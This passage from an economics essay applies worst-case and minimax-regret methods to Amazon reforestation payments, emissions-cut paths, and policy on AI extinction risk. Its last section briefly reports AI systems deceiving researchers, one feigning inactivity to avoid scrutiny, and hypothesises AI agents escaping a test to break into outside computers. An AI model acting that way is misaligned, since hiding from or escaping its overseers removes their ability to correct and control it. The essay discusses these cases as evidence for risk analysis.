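The 2% is about one standard error of the overall level in the carbon regression, so it is plausible. In the cattle regression, the standard error of the overall level is about 6%, so a uniform fall of a quarter would be more than four standard errors. A fall concentrated in a few river basins with poor records would be much more plausible. The graphs don't show which kind of fall the planner fears, because they show the most distorted sites and only rank the rest.

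A smaller worst case in the same study is much easier to judge. In a run with 78 larger sites, the price of cattle switches between a low and a high level, and a separate penalty limits how far the adversary can change the chances of switching. With that penalty at 0.5, the first-year chances are:

| | Low price lasts another year | High price lasts another year |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 71% | 83% |
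| Worst case, no payment | 98% | 16% |
| Worst case, $15 payment | 74% | 80% |

If the chances in the middle row continued, low prices would last about 50 years on average and high prices little more than one year. The two decades of price data used for the baseline are easily enough to rule that out. At a payment of $15, the planner has little reason to worry about cattle prices, and the worst case is ordinary.

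### The emissions price that history implies

To predict what Brazil would do without payments, Assunção and colleagues looked for the emissions price that would have led their planner to clear as much forest as Brazil actually cleared between 1995 and 2008. They call this the shadow price. It depends on how fearful they assume the planner was:

| ξ | ∞ (no fear) | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
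| Shadow price per ton | $6.80 | $5.60 | $4.80 | $2.80 |

A planner who doubts that cattle will be profitable clears less forest. A model with such a planner can therefore match past clearing only if the planner cared less about emissions. When Assunção and colleagues add this doubt and keep the emissions price at $6.80, farmland stops growing. When they add it and lower the price to $4.80, farmland grows slightly more than it would without the doubt.

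This offset carries over to the payments, because the fearful planner starts from a lower price of its own:

| Payment per ton | Net capture over 30 years, no fear (billion tons) | Net capture over 30 years, ξ = 1 (billion tons) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −14.7 | −16.9 |
| $10 | 13.7 | 13.0 |
| $15 | 16.3 | 15.9 |
| $25 | 17.8 | 17.4 |

The study's main result is that a price of $25 a ton turns net emissions of about 15 billion tons into net capture of about 18 billion. Brazil would give up cattle output worth $360 billion and still be $264 billion better off. In the model, a price of $10 is enough to produce net capture, but Brazil gains much less.

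The result at $25 barely depends on fear because emissions charges already exceed what the average hectare of pasture earns. The payment raises the total emissions price to $31.80, so the cattle's emissions alone cost about $67 a year per hectare, compared with earnings of $57. This doesn't count any carbon that the trees would absorb.

The forecast without payments is less secure because it assumes that Brazil's governments in 1995–2008 had the same doubts as the planner has now. If they were confident and the doubts are new, the price should stay at $6.80, and the doubts alone would stop farmland from growing. We cannot tell from deforestation data whether those governments were confident and valued a ton at $6.80 or had doubts and valued it at $4.80, just as we could not separate doubt from risk aversion using asset prices.

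Governments may also have come to value the forest more. The Rio Times' *Brazil Deforestation Cut Valued at US$216bn* (2026) says that Brazil cut its clearing rate by more than 80% between 2004 and 2012, and that its space agency recently reported record-low clearing. Estimates based on a price inferred from 1995–2008 may therefore overstate how much forest Brazil would clear without payments.

### Choosing what to measure

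Climate Policy Initiative's *Carbon and the Fate of the Amazon* tells policymakers that the analysis considers "the uncertainty inherent to the measurements". The worst case is more useful because it identifies the measurements that matter most to the plan. These are cattle yields without payments and carbon yields with them. Both can be checked by collecting more data, unlike the date of a fusion breakthrough. Someone who doubts an estimate can send foresters to measure trees in sample plots or collect sales records from ranches.

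A measurement is worth making if it could change the decision, which a large shift does not guarantee. At $25, better carbon data would change what the buyers pay but would rarely change which land Brazil reforests. Better cattle data could change the plan if payments are small or absent, especially where cattle and forest are almost equally valuable. A sensible survey would start with the sites that rank high on the map, then keep those where a plausible result would change the decision.

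Measurements on the ground could also reveal errors that the adversary cannot consider. Assunção and colleagues cite an estimate that the whole Amazon forest holds 123 billion tons of carbon, give or take 31 billion, or 25%. In their regression, the uncertainty in the overall level is about 2%. The regression would fit just as well if the satellite overstated carbon everywhere. *Carbon Prices and Forest Preservation Over Space and Time* (Assunção, Hansen and colleagues, 2023), an early draft, used the error estimates that came with the satellite map. The 2026 version takes its uncertainty from the regressions instead, so its planner is probably too confident about carbon.

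Assunção and colleagues did check one important assumption, their regrowth curve, against observations of 21.3 million hectares of recovering forest. They found that the curve was not too optimistic and that young forests absorb carbon somewhat faster than it implies. The adversary cannot change the speed of regrowth, but if forests recovered at half the assumed speed, the discounted carbon capture from a regrown hectare would fall by about 24%, roughly ten times the worst-case reduction in carbon yields.

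### What graphs of single sites hide

Many small shifts can add up to an implausible worst case. Suppose a worst case lowers each of 100 unrelated quantities by 0.3 standard deviations. Someone who learned the true value of one quantity would have a detection error probability of 44%, so that shift would look plausible on a graph, but the probability would fall to 7% for someone who learned all 100. Because the Amazon sites are related, a reader can't simply add up their separate relative entropies and would need the relative entropy of the whole worst case. The study reports only how the sites rank.

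The graphs also omit dangers that the model excludes. In the model, clearing one site does not dry out the forest at another, and standing forest loses no carbon to fire or logging. Researchers fear, however, that clearing 20% to 25% of the Amazon could make large areas unable to support rainforest. The Stockholm Environment Institute's *Protecting tropical forests is more cost-effective for biodiversity and climate than restoration* compares restoring forests with protecting them and preventing disturbances such as fire and logging, and favors protection. Araujo, Costa and Sant’Anna (2026), in *Efficient Conservation of the Brazilian Amazon*, model the decisions of individual farmers instead of a planner. They estimate that Brazil would eventually release 42 billion tons if nothing changed.

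Revisions to the model have changed its results about as much as adding fear does. In Scheinkman's 2024 slides, farmland without payments grew to about 25% of the region, compared with about 20% in the 2026 version. Hansen and Scheinkman (2025), in *Emission Prices, Biomass, and Biodiversity in Tropical Forests*, reported emissions without payments of 17 billion tons over 30 years, compared with about 15 billion in the 2026 version. Adding fear at ξ = 1 raises the 2026 figure by a similar amount, from 14.7 to 16.9 billion tons.

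A better display of the beliefs behind the plan would need just two maps, since the plan depends only on average yields. One would show the percentage change in the average cattle yield at each site, and the other would show the change in carbon. Assunção and colleagues have put their code and data online, so a skeptical rancher or forester with some programming help could draw both.

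## Emissions cuts chosen by minimax regret: worst cases without stated weights

The planner for the Amazon started from a baseline distribution and ended with a worst-case one. Some climate economists never assign probabilities to competing models. They list the models that might be right and choose a policy by minimax regret, a rule the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951. A policy's regret in a given future is how much worse it does than the best policy for that future. The rule is to choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

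Regret excludes losses that no policy could prevent, so a model with severe unavoidable losses cannot dominate the calculation the way the Fuhrer-Moore model did for the euro area. Of the six interest-rate rules Kuester and Wieland compare, the equal-weight rule has the smallest maximum regret, at 0.5, while their minimax rule has 1.8.

### The case against weights

Climate scientists usually average their models' forecasts, weighting them equally or giving more weight to the models they consider more accurate. Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio (2021), in *Addressing Partial Identification in Climate Modeling and Policy Analysis*, called the choice of weights problematic and proposed minimax regret as a way to do without them. Manski (2026), in *Credible Climate Planning Under Uncertainty*, repeats the argument and notes that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change knows of no universal method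 for weighting models.

Heal and Millner (2013), in *Uncertainty and Decision in Climate Change Economics*, explain that modelers calibrate their models on related data, so ten models that agree are not ten independent pieces of evidence. Scientists also cannot run a controlled experiment on the Earth's climate to find out which model is right.

Probabilities make even less sense when people disagree about values. William Nordhaus discounted the welfare of future generations at 3% a year and the economist Nicholas Stern at 0.1%, and no data could show that either was wrong. In *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting*, DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad (2022) therefore combined six climate models with seven discount rates, from 1% to 7%. They ran nine versions of the analysis with different costs and damages. In every version, the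 policy with the smallest maximum regret was one designed for a 2% discount rate and one of the three models with the most warming. They hope the rule can build consensus, because people with different values can each see what a policy would cost by their own standards.

That hope depends on comparing one person's regret with another's. In one of the study's examples, doing nothing costs more than the best policy by 38.5% of the present value of future world output if the discount rate is 1%, but by only 0.3% if the rate is 5%. Low rates tend to produce the largest regrets because they give the distant future more weight, so someone who favors 5% may not consider minimax regret a neutral way to settle the dispute.

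### One hundred models and one hundred policies

Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, applied minimax regret to a much longer list. They combined:

- five scenarios for population, economic growth and emissions without new climate policy
- two climate models
- two dates, 2050 and 2100, after which the world can remove more carbon dioxide than it emits
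- five estimates of the damage from warming

This gives 100 combinations, which they call model structures. For each structure, they found the path of emissions cuts from 2020 to 2300 that maximizes expected welfare. They then tested all 100 paths in all 100 structures, which produced 10,000 regrets. Within each structure, they averaged over uncertain numbers, such as the strength of warming, using ordinary probabilities, but they gave no weights to the structures themselves.

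The earliest candidate path ends net emissions in 2040, and about 80% of the paths do so only after 2050. Rennels and colleagues compared three ways of choosing a policy:

| What the planner minimizes or maximizes | Paths considered | End of net emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest maximum regret | The 100 candidates | 2050 |
| Smallest average regret | The 100 candidates | 2050 |
| Highest average welfare, with equal weights | Any feasible path | Nearly 30 years later |

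Under the minimax-regret policy, peak warming averages 2.2°C across the 100 structures and never exceeds 2.6°C. Across all combinations of policy and structure, peak warming averages 2.6°C and reaches 5°C. Rennels and colleagues conclude that planners averse to regret should cut emissions faster than planners who average over models.

### The futures that produce the most regret

Rennels and colleagues display scenarios instead of probabilities. They plot every combination of policy and structure, with regret on one axis and the distance between actual and optimal total emissions on the other. A black outline marks the structure in which each policy has its largest regret. Other versions of the graph use color to show each point's damage estimate and socioeconomic scenario.

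The largest regrets come from policies that cut emissions too slowly in futures where warming does lasting harm to economic growth, especially if emissions without climate policy would have been high. In four of the five damage estimates, heat lowers output only in the year it occurs. In the fifth, which Marshall Burke and coauthors published in 2015, heat lowers growth, so the losses accumulate. If growth fell from 2% to 1.5% a year, for example, output after a century would be about 39% lower than if growth had stayed at 2%.

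Because of these futures, emitting too much carbon leads to larger regrets than emitting too little. Policies that emit about 500 billion tons too much, roughly 50 years of emissions at the current rate, have about four times the average regret of policies that emit 500 billion tons too little, and about fifteen times the maximum regret. The comparison of averages still involves weights, because counting every combination once treats them all as equally important.

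A scenario is easier to discuss than a shift in a distribution. Economists already argue about whether warming permanently slows growth, and someone who has never heard of relative entropy can follow that debate. A skeptic can also see from the display which part of the study to examine first.

Burke's estimate has a serious weakness. It implies that countries are most productive at an average temperature of about 13°C, so cold countries gain from warming. Extended to 2300, it makes some of them, such as Finland and Mongolia, thousands of times richer than they would otherwise be, which would outweigh the ruin of hot countries. Rennels and colleagues justifiably call this result unrealistic, and they cap each country's gain at 500% of its output without warming. The most influential damage estimate in the study therefore looks catastrophic partly because of this cap. Warming may still do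 lasting harm to growth, but this equation is weak evidence of how large that harm would be two centuries from now.

### Recovering the weights

The display shows which futures matter, but not how likely they would have to be to justify the policy. We can often work out those probabilities, much as Kuester and Wieland recovered a prior from their minimax rule.

Suppose a planner chooses a level of emissions cuts, a, between 0 and 1. In nine of ten structures, cuts are a waste, and regret is a². In the tenth, full cuts are best, and regret is 4(1 − a)².

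| Cuts | Regret in each of the nine | Regret in the tenth | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 0.40 |
| 0.31 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.28 |
| 0.67 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.90 |

The minimax regret choice is a = 2/3, where the two regrets are equal. At that point, slightly deeper cuts raise regret in the nine structures at a rate of 4/3 and lower it in the tenth at a rate of 8/3. These effects cancel if the tenth structure has a weight of 1/3 and the other nine share 2/3, so a Bayesian with those weights would also choose 2/3. If all ten structures are weighted equally, the tenth gets only 1/10 and the best choice is 0.31.

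The two planners can now have a useful argument, because anyone who recommends 2/3 has to either explain why the tenth structure deserves more than three times its equal share of the weight or defend the extra cuts as caution.

Such weights are sure to exist if, as in this example, the planner can blend any two policies and regret in each structure is convex. Convex means that a blend's regret is never higher than the average of the two policies' regrets, weighted in the same proportions as the blend. Otherwise, such weights may not exist. Suppose a planner has only three plans, whose regrets in two possible futures are 0 and 10, 10 and 0, and 6 and 6. Minimax regret picks the last plan, but no Bayesian would, because at any weights one of the other two has an average regret of 5 or less.

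The example also shows the best argument for minimax regret over equal weights, which is that duplicating a model doesn't change the result. If modelers added 90 more copies of the mild structure, equal weighting would reduce the cuts from 0.31 to 0.04, while minimax regret would keep them at 2/3. Decision theorists consider this desirable, and TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) list it as an axiom called "column duplication". It matters for Rennels and colleagues' list because two of their five damage estimates are versions of the same statistical study. Equal weighting gives that study 40% of the weight and lasting harm to growth 20%, only because of how many equations economists happened to publish.

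But if 99 research groups had reached the mild view independently, their agreement would be evidence, and minimax regret would ignore it. Heal and Millner explain that a rule that needs no likelihoods is useful when none are available, but ignores useful information when some are. Rennels and colleagues reject equal weights partly because some structures are known to be more plausible than others, and they cite a survey in which experts judged emissions scenarios unequally likely. That is a good reason to reject equal weights, but their own rule cannot use the survey either.

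### What is on the list

Adding copies of an existing structure doesn't change the minimax-regret choice, but adding a single new structure can. If we add one in which cuts are very expensive, with a regret of 4a², the choice falls from 2/3 to 1/2.

Rennels and colleagues include no structure of this kind. Their two versions of abatement costs differ only in when the world can start removing more carbon than it emits. They vary the costs within each structure but average over those variations before calculating regret, so the display never shows the case of a planner who faces very high costs. They acknowledge that they found few usable cost models. The lopsided regrets may partly reflect this, since the study covers a wider range of assumptions about damage than about the cost of preventing it.

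The choice can also depend on policies that nobody would adopt. Suppose slow cuts cost 2 in a mild future and 10 in a severe one, while fast cuts cost 8 and 3. The largest regrets are 7 for slow cuts and 6 for fast ones, so the planner cuts fast. Suppose the planner also considers making no cuts, which costs 0 in the mild future and 20 in the severe one. The planner would never choose this option, but including it raises the largest regret of fast cuts to 8, so the planner switches to slow cuts. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) recounts that critics have known about this weakness since Savage's original paper.

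Rennels and colleagues reduce the problem by comparing every policy with the best feasible path for each structure, so adding more candidates would not change the comparison. However, they assume annual emissions can fall by at most 2.2 billion tons of carbon dioxide each year. A different limit could change the regrets of every policy, including those whose cuts never reach the limit.

### Where the thirty years come from

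Aversion to regret may not explain the gap of nearly 30 years, the study's most striking result. A policy's average regret is the average of the best achievable welfare in each structure minus the policy's own average welfare. The first term is the same for every policy, so minimizing average regret is the same as maximizing average welfare. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (Lim and Park, 2026) shows this for any fixed set of weights.

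By the study's formulas, the last two rows of the results table use the same criterion with the same equal weights and differ only in the paths the planner may choose. With equal weights, net emissions also end in 2050 if the planner has to pick one of the 100 candidates, but decades later if the planner can choose any feasible path.

The minimax-regret policy is best compared with the other policy that came from the 100 candidates. The two are nearly identical until 2050, and differ mainly in that the minimax-regret policy starts large-scale carbon removal decades sooner. Rennels and colleagues take the agreement up to 2050 as a sign that the result does not depend much on how they summarize regret. The agreement also means that a planner with equal weights and no special aversion to regret would choose 2050 from the same list. We don't know which policy would minimize the maximum regret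 if the candidates included every path.

The ten-structure example shows how much a short list of policies can change the results. If the planner can choose only policies that are ideal for some structure, the options are 0 and 1. Minimax regret then gives 1 instead of 2/3, and equal weighting gives 0 instead of 0.31. Each result moves by about a third, nearly as much as the original difference between the two methods. The recovered weight also changes, since full cuts are now the better option for anyone who gives the tenth structure a weight of at least 1/5.

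### When the recovered weights make no sense

Lim and Park applied something close to Good's test to minimax regret in medicine. Suppose researchers assign patients to an old or a new treatment by flipping coins. Of 1,000 patients on the old treatment, 550 recover, and of 100 on the new one, 99 recover. Minimax regret recommends the old treatment because the rule, in effect, subtracts each treatment's failures from its successes, which gives the old treatment 100 (550 − 450) and the new one 98 (99 − 1).

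Lim and Park proved that every prior that supports this rule assigns probability 1 to the two recovery rates differing by about 2.3 percentage points, in either direction. In the trial, the rates differed by 44 points, with a standard error of about 2. The example is extreme, because coin flips would almost never divide patients so unevenly. But it shows that a rule with no stated probabilities can still depend on a belief its users would reject at once. Lim and Park use the prior only to check whether a decision maker would still follow the rule after seeing the data.

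A similar check on the climate policy would not need new simulations. An analyst could use the 10,000 regrets to look for weights that give the chosen policy a lower average regret than each of the other 99. These requirements are 99 linear inequalities, and standard software can find weights that satisfy them or show that none exist. Many sets of weights might work, and the most informative would put as little weight as possible on the 20 structures with lasting harm to growth. Few economists would object to the policy on that ground if it needed only 5% on those structures, but economists would have good reason to object if it needed 60%.

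## Arguments about AI risk: what a displayed worst case would have to contain

Some researchers fear that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill much of humanity, either because people use it to make weapons or because the systems escape human control. Some people argue that governments should guard against such a catastrophe because nobody knows its probability. Others argue that an unknown probability cannot justify restricting a useful technology. We can apply Good's test to both sides by asking what someone would have to believe for the recommended policy to be the best one.

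No published argument about AI catastrophe appears to display a worst-case model. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) comes fairly close by setting out the maximin and minimax-regret rules for decisions about AI that far exceeds human ability. Sytsma (2025), in *Managing AI's Economic Future*, tested policies in thousands of possible futures, but these differ in growth and inequality, not in catastrophe. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls the suitability of such methods for the most capable AI systems "largely untested".

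To apply the method in Hansen's slides for the Becker Friedman Institute (2026) to AI, an analyst needs a baseline, a set of alternatives, and the loss from each policy in each possible future.

### Three arguments and what they leave out

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, by the economist Charles Jones (2025), supplies the most of what a displayed worst case would have to contain. Jones assumes a 1% chance that AI kills everyone within about ten years. He also assumes that safety spending can remove at most half of this risk, and that spending one year's entire output would remove half of the removable part. He values each life at $10 million, the figure US agencies use, which is about 180 years of average consumption. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output on safety every year for a decade.

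Jones also drew the parameters at random 10 million times, with the risk anywhere between 0 and 2%. The best share of output to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1%, and in a third of the runs it was zero because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. But the planner in each run knows the true parameters, so the 8.1% is an average of choices made under certainty. A real government has to pick one share without knowing the true parameters. Jones assumes that companies will build advanced AI whatever happens, so the study doesn't estimate the cost of stopping them.

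In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), the law professor Matthew Tokson argues for regulating AI even without a precise probability of catastrophe. He recommends maximin, choosing the policy with the best worst-case outcome, and supports modest steps such as SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the largest models. But maximin provides no reason to prefer the bill if extinction remains possible after it passes, because the worst outcome is then the same with or without it. This is true even if the bill cuts the chance of extinction from 10% to 1%. Tokson needs probabilities to count that reduction in the bill's favor. He does cite a survey in which most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something similar at 10% or more, and he argues that people can estimate the risk by multiplying the probabilities of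 the steps that lead to it.

In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) examines when maximin is reasonable, using three conditions from the philosopher John Rawls: nobody can assign probabilities, the bad outcomes are unacceptable, and the choosers care little about what they give up for safety. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner added that the threat must be realistic. Sunstein finds this puzzling, because anyone who can dismiss a threat as unrealistic must know something about its probability.

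For AI, the condition about cost is the hardest to meet. Sunstein expects that eliminating AI's worst case would also eliminate extraordinary gains in wealth, health and safety. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses one of his earlier principles to argue that governments may regulate AI without conclusive evidence. That may be right, but the principle does not determine how much of those gains is worth giving up.

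The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach the opposite conclusion from Tokson. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that forecasters have no record of similar events and no tested theory, so their numbers are guesses. They want governments to reject policies that make sense only if the risk is high, notably restrictions on AI development. They add that such restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction, but this is also a claim about a probability and is open to the same objection.

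Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to limit people's freedom. This is a defensible principle of government, but it isn't evidence about AI. Someone who accepts it can oppose restrictions without claiming they would backfire.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means preparing society to limit harm and recover from it. Their proposals include early-warning systems, stronger defenses against hacking, protection for whistleblowers, and wide access to AI, partly through models that anyone can download. They want policies to remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the key assumptions behind them are wrong. They concede that downloadable models could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, but still recommend cautiously promoting them. That recommendation is not robust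 by their own standard. To defend it, they would have to say how unlikely they think such an AI is, or how much society would lose without the models.

| | Jones | Tokson | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1% chance of extinction in about ten years | None, but cites experts who say 10% or more | None |
| Alternatives | A range for each parameter | Catastrophe or no catastrophe | Ordinary technology or uncontrollable superintelligence |
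| Loss from catastrophe | $10 million a life | Extinction, with no value attached | No value attached |
| Loss from the recommended policy | The money spent | Mentioned but not estimated | Superintelligence may be harder to control |
| Worst-case model for that policy | None | None | A danger described in words, without a probability |

### The size of the loss decides the answer

Jones's baseline is specific enough that we can add an adversary. The exponential tilt multiplies the odds of extinction by exp(loss/θ), where the loss is how much worse extinction is than survival. The baseline 1% probability of extinction becomes 17% if loss/θ is 3, 60% if it is 5 and 97% if it is 8.

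Two people who agree about everything concerning AI can still get very different worst-case probabilities of extinction if they count different numbers of future generations. Jones's main calculation counts only people alive today. Another version adds one future generation of the same size and gives each of its members twice the value, because they have their whole lives ahead of them. That triples the loss from extinction, and a second such generation would make it five times as large. Suppose θ equals the loss to people alive today. The worst-case probability is then 2.7% for someone who counts only those people, 17% for someone who adds one generation, and 60% for someone who adds two. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, adding future generations would make extinction worse but leave its probability at 1%.

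We could prevent this by raising θ in proportion to the loss, which keeps the worst-case probability fixed. But then the analyst is in effect choosing that probability, and might as well say so. A limit on relative entropy has the same effect. With only two outcomes, it is a cap on the probability of the bad one.

The tilt fails if extinction has no finite value, as it might for someone who counts everyone who could ever live. The worst-case probability is then 100% for any θ and any baseline above zero. A cap would keep the probability at, say, 17%, but 17% of an infinite loss still outweighs every cost. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God. Anyone using a worst-case model here has to put a finite value on extinction and publish it.

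With Jones's value for people alive today, the calculation stays finite. If we keep all his other assumptions and let the planner grow more fearful, his equations give:

| Loss/θ | Worst-case chance of extinction, after the spending | Share of output spent on safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no fear) | 0.7% | 16% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 21% |
| 3 | 10% | 34% |
| 5 | 44% | 44% |
| 8 | 94% | 47% |

The last two rows give nearly the same policy, so proving that 94% was absurd would hardly change the budget if 44% still seemed reasonable. Jones assumes that money can remove only half of the risk, and this assumption limits spending more than the planner's fear does. Beyond a loss/θ of about 7, more fear lowers spending, as it eventually did for green research.

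These probabilities also do not justify the plan, which is the same fault we saw with green research. Someone who believed the 10% in the third row, and agreed with Jones about the share of the risk that money removes, would spend 45% of output instead of 34%. Spending 34% suits someone who believes the 10% but thinks an extra dollar removes only about a third of the share that Jones assumes. An accurate display would therefore have to show both how likely extinction is and how well safety spending works in the worst case.

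### What uneventful years can rule out

The historical record limited how far the adversary could distort the model of consumption growth, but there is no such record for AI catastrophe. Suppose the annual chance of a catastrophe is 0.1% in one model and 1% in another, and a statistician must choose between them after three years of data. If no catastrophe has occurred, the statistician will choose 0.1%. When the true chance is 1%, three years pass without a catastrophe 97% of the time, so the statistician chooses the wrong model 97% of the time. When the true chance is 0.1%, the statistician is wrong only if a catastrophe occurs, which happens 0.3% of the time. The detection error probability, which is the average of these two error rates, is therefore 49%.

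Yet the first model implies a 5% chance of catastrophe over 50 years, and the second implies 39%. If we accepted every worst case with a detection error of at least 20%, the adversary could raise the yearly chance from 0.1% to 26%.

Waiting reduces the detection error only slowly, to 46% after ten years and 33% after 50. If the catastrophe is extinction, it can happen only once, so the error never falls below about 15%, and reaching that level would take about 250 years. Anyone who runs the test will also find that extinction has not happened yet, because it would leave no one to run the test.

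These figures assume a constant yearly chance, which makes the test look stronger than it is because AI systems change quickly. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, points out that a trend fitted to deaths from AI so far would probably imply a tiny chance of extinction. But that trend would describe today's systems rather than the later ones people are worried about.

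### Forecasts as a substitute

Without a useful record, we can at least compare a worst case with what informed people believe. Several groups have published estimates:

| Who | What they were estimating | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in a 2022 tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 0.38%, with a quarter above 1% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 3%, middle half from 0.25% to 12% |
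| AI researchers in a survey published in 2024 | Existential risk from AI | Median 5% or 10%, depending on the question |
| A group of skeptics | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.1% |
| A group of concerned experts | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 25% |
| Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, in 2026 | Catastrophic harm if governments do not regulate AI properly | 10% to 25% |

Superforecasters are people with unusually good records of predicting events such as elections and wars. The tournament figures come from Narayanan and Kapoor, and the survey from Jones. Lohn's *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026) compares the skeptics with the concerned group. The OECD's *Anthropic CEO Warns of Existential AI Risks and Imminent Superhuman Capabilities* (2026) reports Amodei's estimate.

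Used as a benchmark, these forecasts exclude some worst cases that the quiet years could not. A worst case of 60% or 97% is far above every figure in the table, so anyone who relies on one should explain what all the forecasters missed. A worst case of 17% is above the upper quartile of the tournament's AI experts but below the concerned group's figure. Some informed people hold this view, and it is about as defensible as a growth forecast near the edge of what the data allow.

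The benchmark is weak, though. The concerned group's estimate is 250 times the skeptics', so a planner can find support for almost any policy by choosing whom to believe. The tournament took place when AI was far less capable than it is now. A forecast for 2100 also reflects whatever precautions the forecaster expects governments to take. Amodei does specify a policy for his estimate, but only loosely, since people disagree about what proper regulation would be. To set a baseline, we would need estimates of the risk under each policy we are considering.

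Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anyone can identify the good forecasters. They imagine one person who knows the true probability of every event and another who is identical except that he never says less than 1%. By a standard scoring method, it would take on the order of 100 million forecasts to tell with confidence which is better. A strong record on elections is therefore little evidence of whether a forecaster's 1% or 0.01% is the better estimate for extinction. This is a good objection to treating any of these numbers as a measurement, but a weaker objection to using them in Good's test, which requires only that a reasonable person could hold the belief.

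Lohn suggests asking experts for two numbers, the strength of the evidence for catastrophe and the strength of the evidence against it, and counting the rest as ignorance. Lohn calls the evidence for catastrophe Belief, and defines Plausibility as 100% minus the evidence against it. The concerned group's 25% could come from people who put 25% on catastrophe, 75% against it and nothing on ignorance. It could also come from people who put 0.1% on catastrophe, 0.3% against it and 99.6% on ignorance, which makes Belief 0.1% and Plausibility 99.7%.

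These questions would help us find out why experts disagree. But Lohn also expects that high Plausibility figures may motivate more aggressive policy, which would be a mistake if nothing else supported the policy. A government that adopted 99.7% as its worst-case probability would treat extinction as almost certain because it had so little evidence against it. The government also has little evidence against the claim that restrictions would cause a catastrophe, so that claim would be highly plausible too.

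### Evidence about the steps in between

Tokson breaks the path to extinction into stages: companies build AI that outperforms people at nearly everything, its aims conflict with ours, and we lose that conflict. Evidence about an early stage can arrive long before a catastrophe does. Narayanan and Kapoor also make claims about these stages, arguing that a system that takes instructions too literally or lacks common sense would fail at minor tasks, and that its developers would fix it long before anyone trusted it with important ones.

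There is already some evidence about the middle stage. Tokson describes an AI system that deleted its data because that was the quickest way to sort it, and another that pretended to be inactive to avoid researchers' scrutiny. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have shown some deception, but consider it an engineering problem that developers can address. Lohn cites evidence that models keep up deceptive behavior 85% of the time, and notes that experts may still not know when a model would begin to deceive people or how society would respond.

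These examples are only weak evidence of extinction risk, and people noticed the behavior, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Narayanan and Kapoor would find it harder to explain a case in which AI agents escaped from a test and broke into another company's computers, because the developer would have failed to catch reckless behavior before it affected outsiders.

A rough calculation shows why such an incident would be stronger evidence than many quiet years. Suppose the incident has a 60% chance of happening within two years under a pessimistic model of AI and a 20% chance under an optimistic one. If it happens, the odds of the pessimistic model against the optimistic one triple. If the models imply yearly chances of catastrophe of 1% and 0.1%, it would take about 120 years without a catastrophe to bring the odds back to where they started.

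The 60% and 20% figures are invented, and anyone who chose such figures after the event could reach any conclusion. Each side would have to publish its own figures beforehand, for events that could happen within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to such forecasts in principle, since they accept that forecasts of AI milestones are useful for policy. A pessimist whose worst case includes AI that hides its aims could state how often careful tests should catch AI doing this by 2028, and lower the probability of that worst case if the tests catch it less often.

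### A worst case for each policy

The only catastrophe considered so far is one that AI causes when governments do too little. Restrictions also have worst cases, including one in which people lose enormous benefits. In an earlier study, Jones found that fairly large extinction risks could be worth taking if AI also reduced mortality. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, which summarizes and extends that study, allows for economic growth without advanced AI and finds that this weakens the case for accepting a high risk. It also considers a pause to work on safety, which would delay the benefits instead of giving them up.

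Another danger is that one country slows down and its rival does not. *AI is not normal technology* warns the United States against slowing its defenses while its adversaries speed up their attacks. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan compare restrictions to a dam that would break if a technical breakthrough made powerful models cheap to train, leaving a society that had relied on it unprepared. They also fear that governments would need ever wider powers over what people may publish and build.

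Continued development could fail politically as well as technically. The Institute for Progress thinks disruption from AI might provoke badly designed laws, such as broad bans on new data centers. A government that declined to adopt careful restrictions might then end up passing laws like these.

A small example shows what happens when the adversary can exploit the dangers on both sides. The losses are in years of national output:

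| Future | Baseline probability | Loss with restrictions | Loss without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI turns out to be safe | 97% | 2 | 0 |
| Unrestricted AI causes a disaster | 2% | 2 | 100 |
| Restrictions let a reckless rival cause a disaster | 1% | 100 | 0 |

At the baseline, the expected loss is 3.0 with restrictions and 2.0 without, so a planner with no fear doesn't restrict AI. If θ is 25, the expected loss less the adversary's penalty is 12 with restrictions and 18 without, so a fearful planner restricts it. But if we swap the 2% and the 1%, the totals become 19 and 11, and the fearful planner doesn't restrict AI either. Fear gives more weight to both disasters, so the decision here depends on which of two small probabilities is greater, and no forecast in the earlier table compares them.

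An analyst can hide this by letting the adversary change only one of the two probabilities. Someone who wants restrictions could tilt the probability of a disaster from unrestricted AI and leave the rival at 1%, and someone who opposes them could do the reverse. Either would mislead the reader despite displaying a worst-case model.

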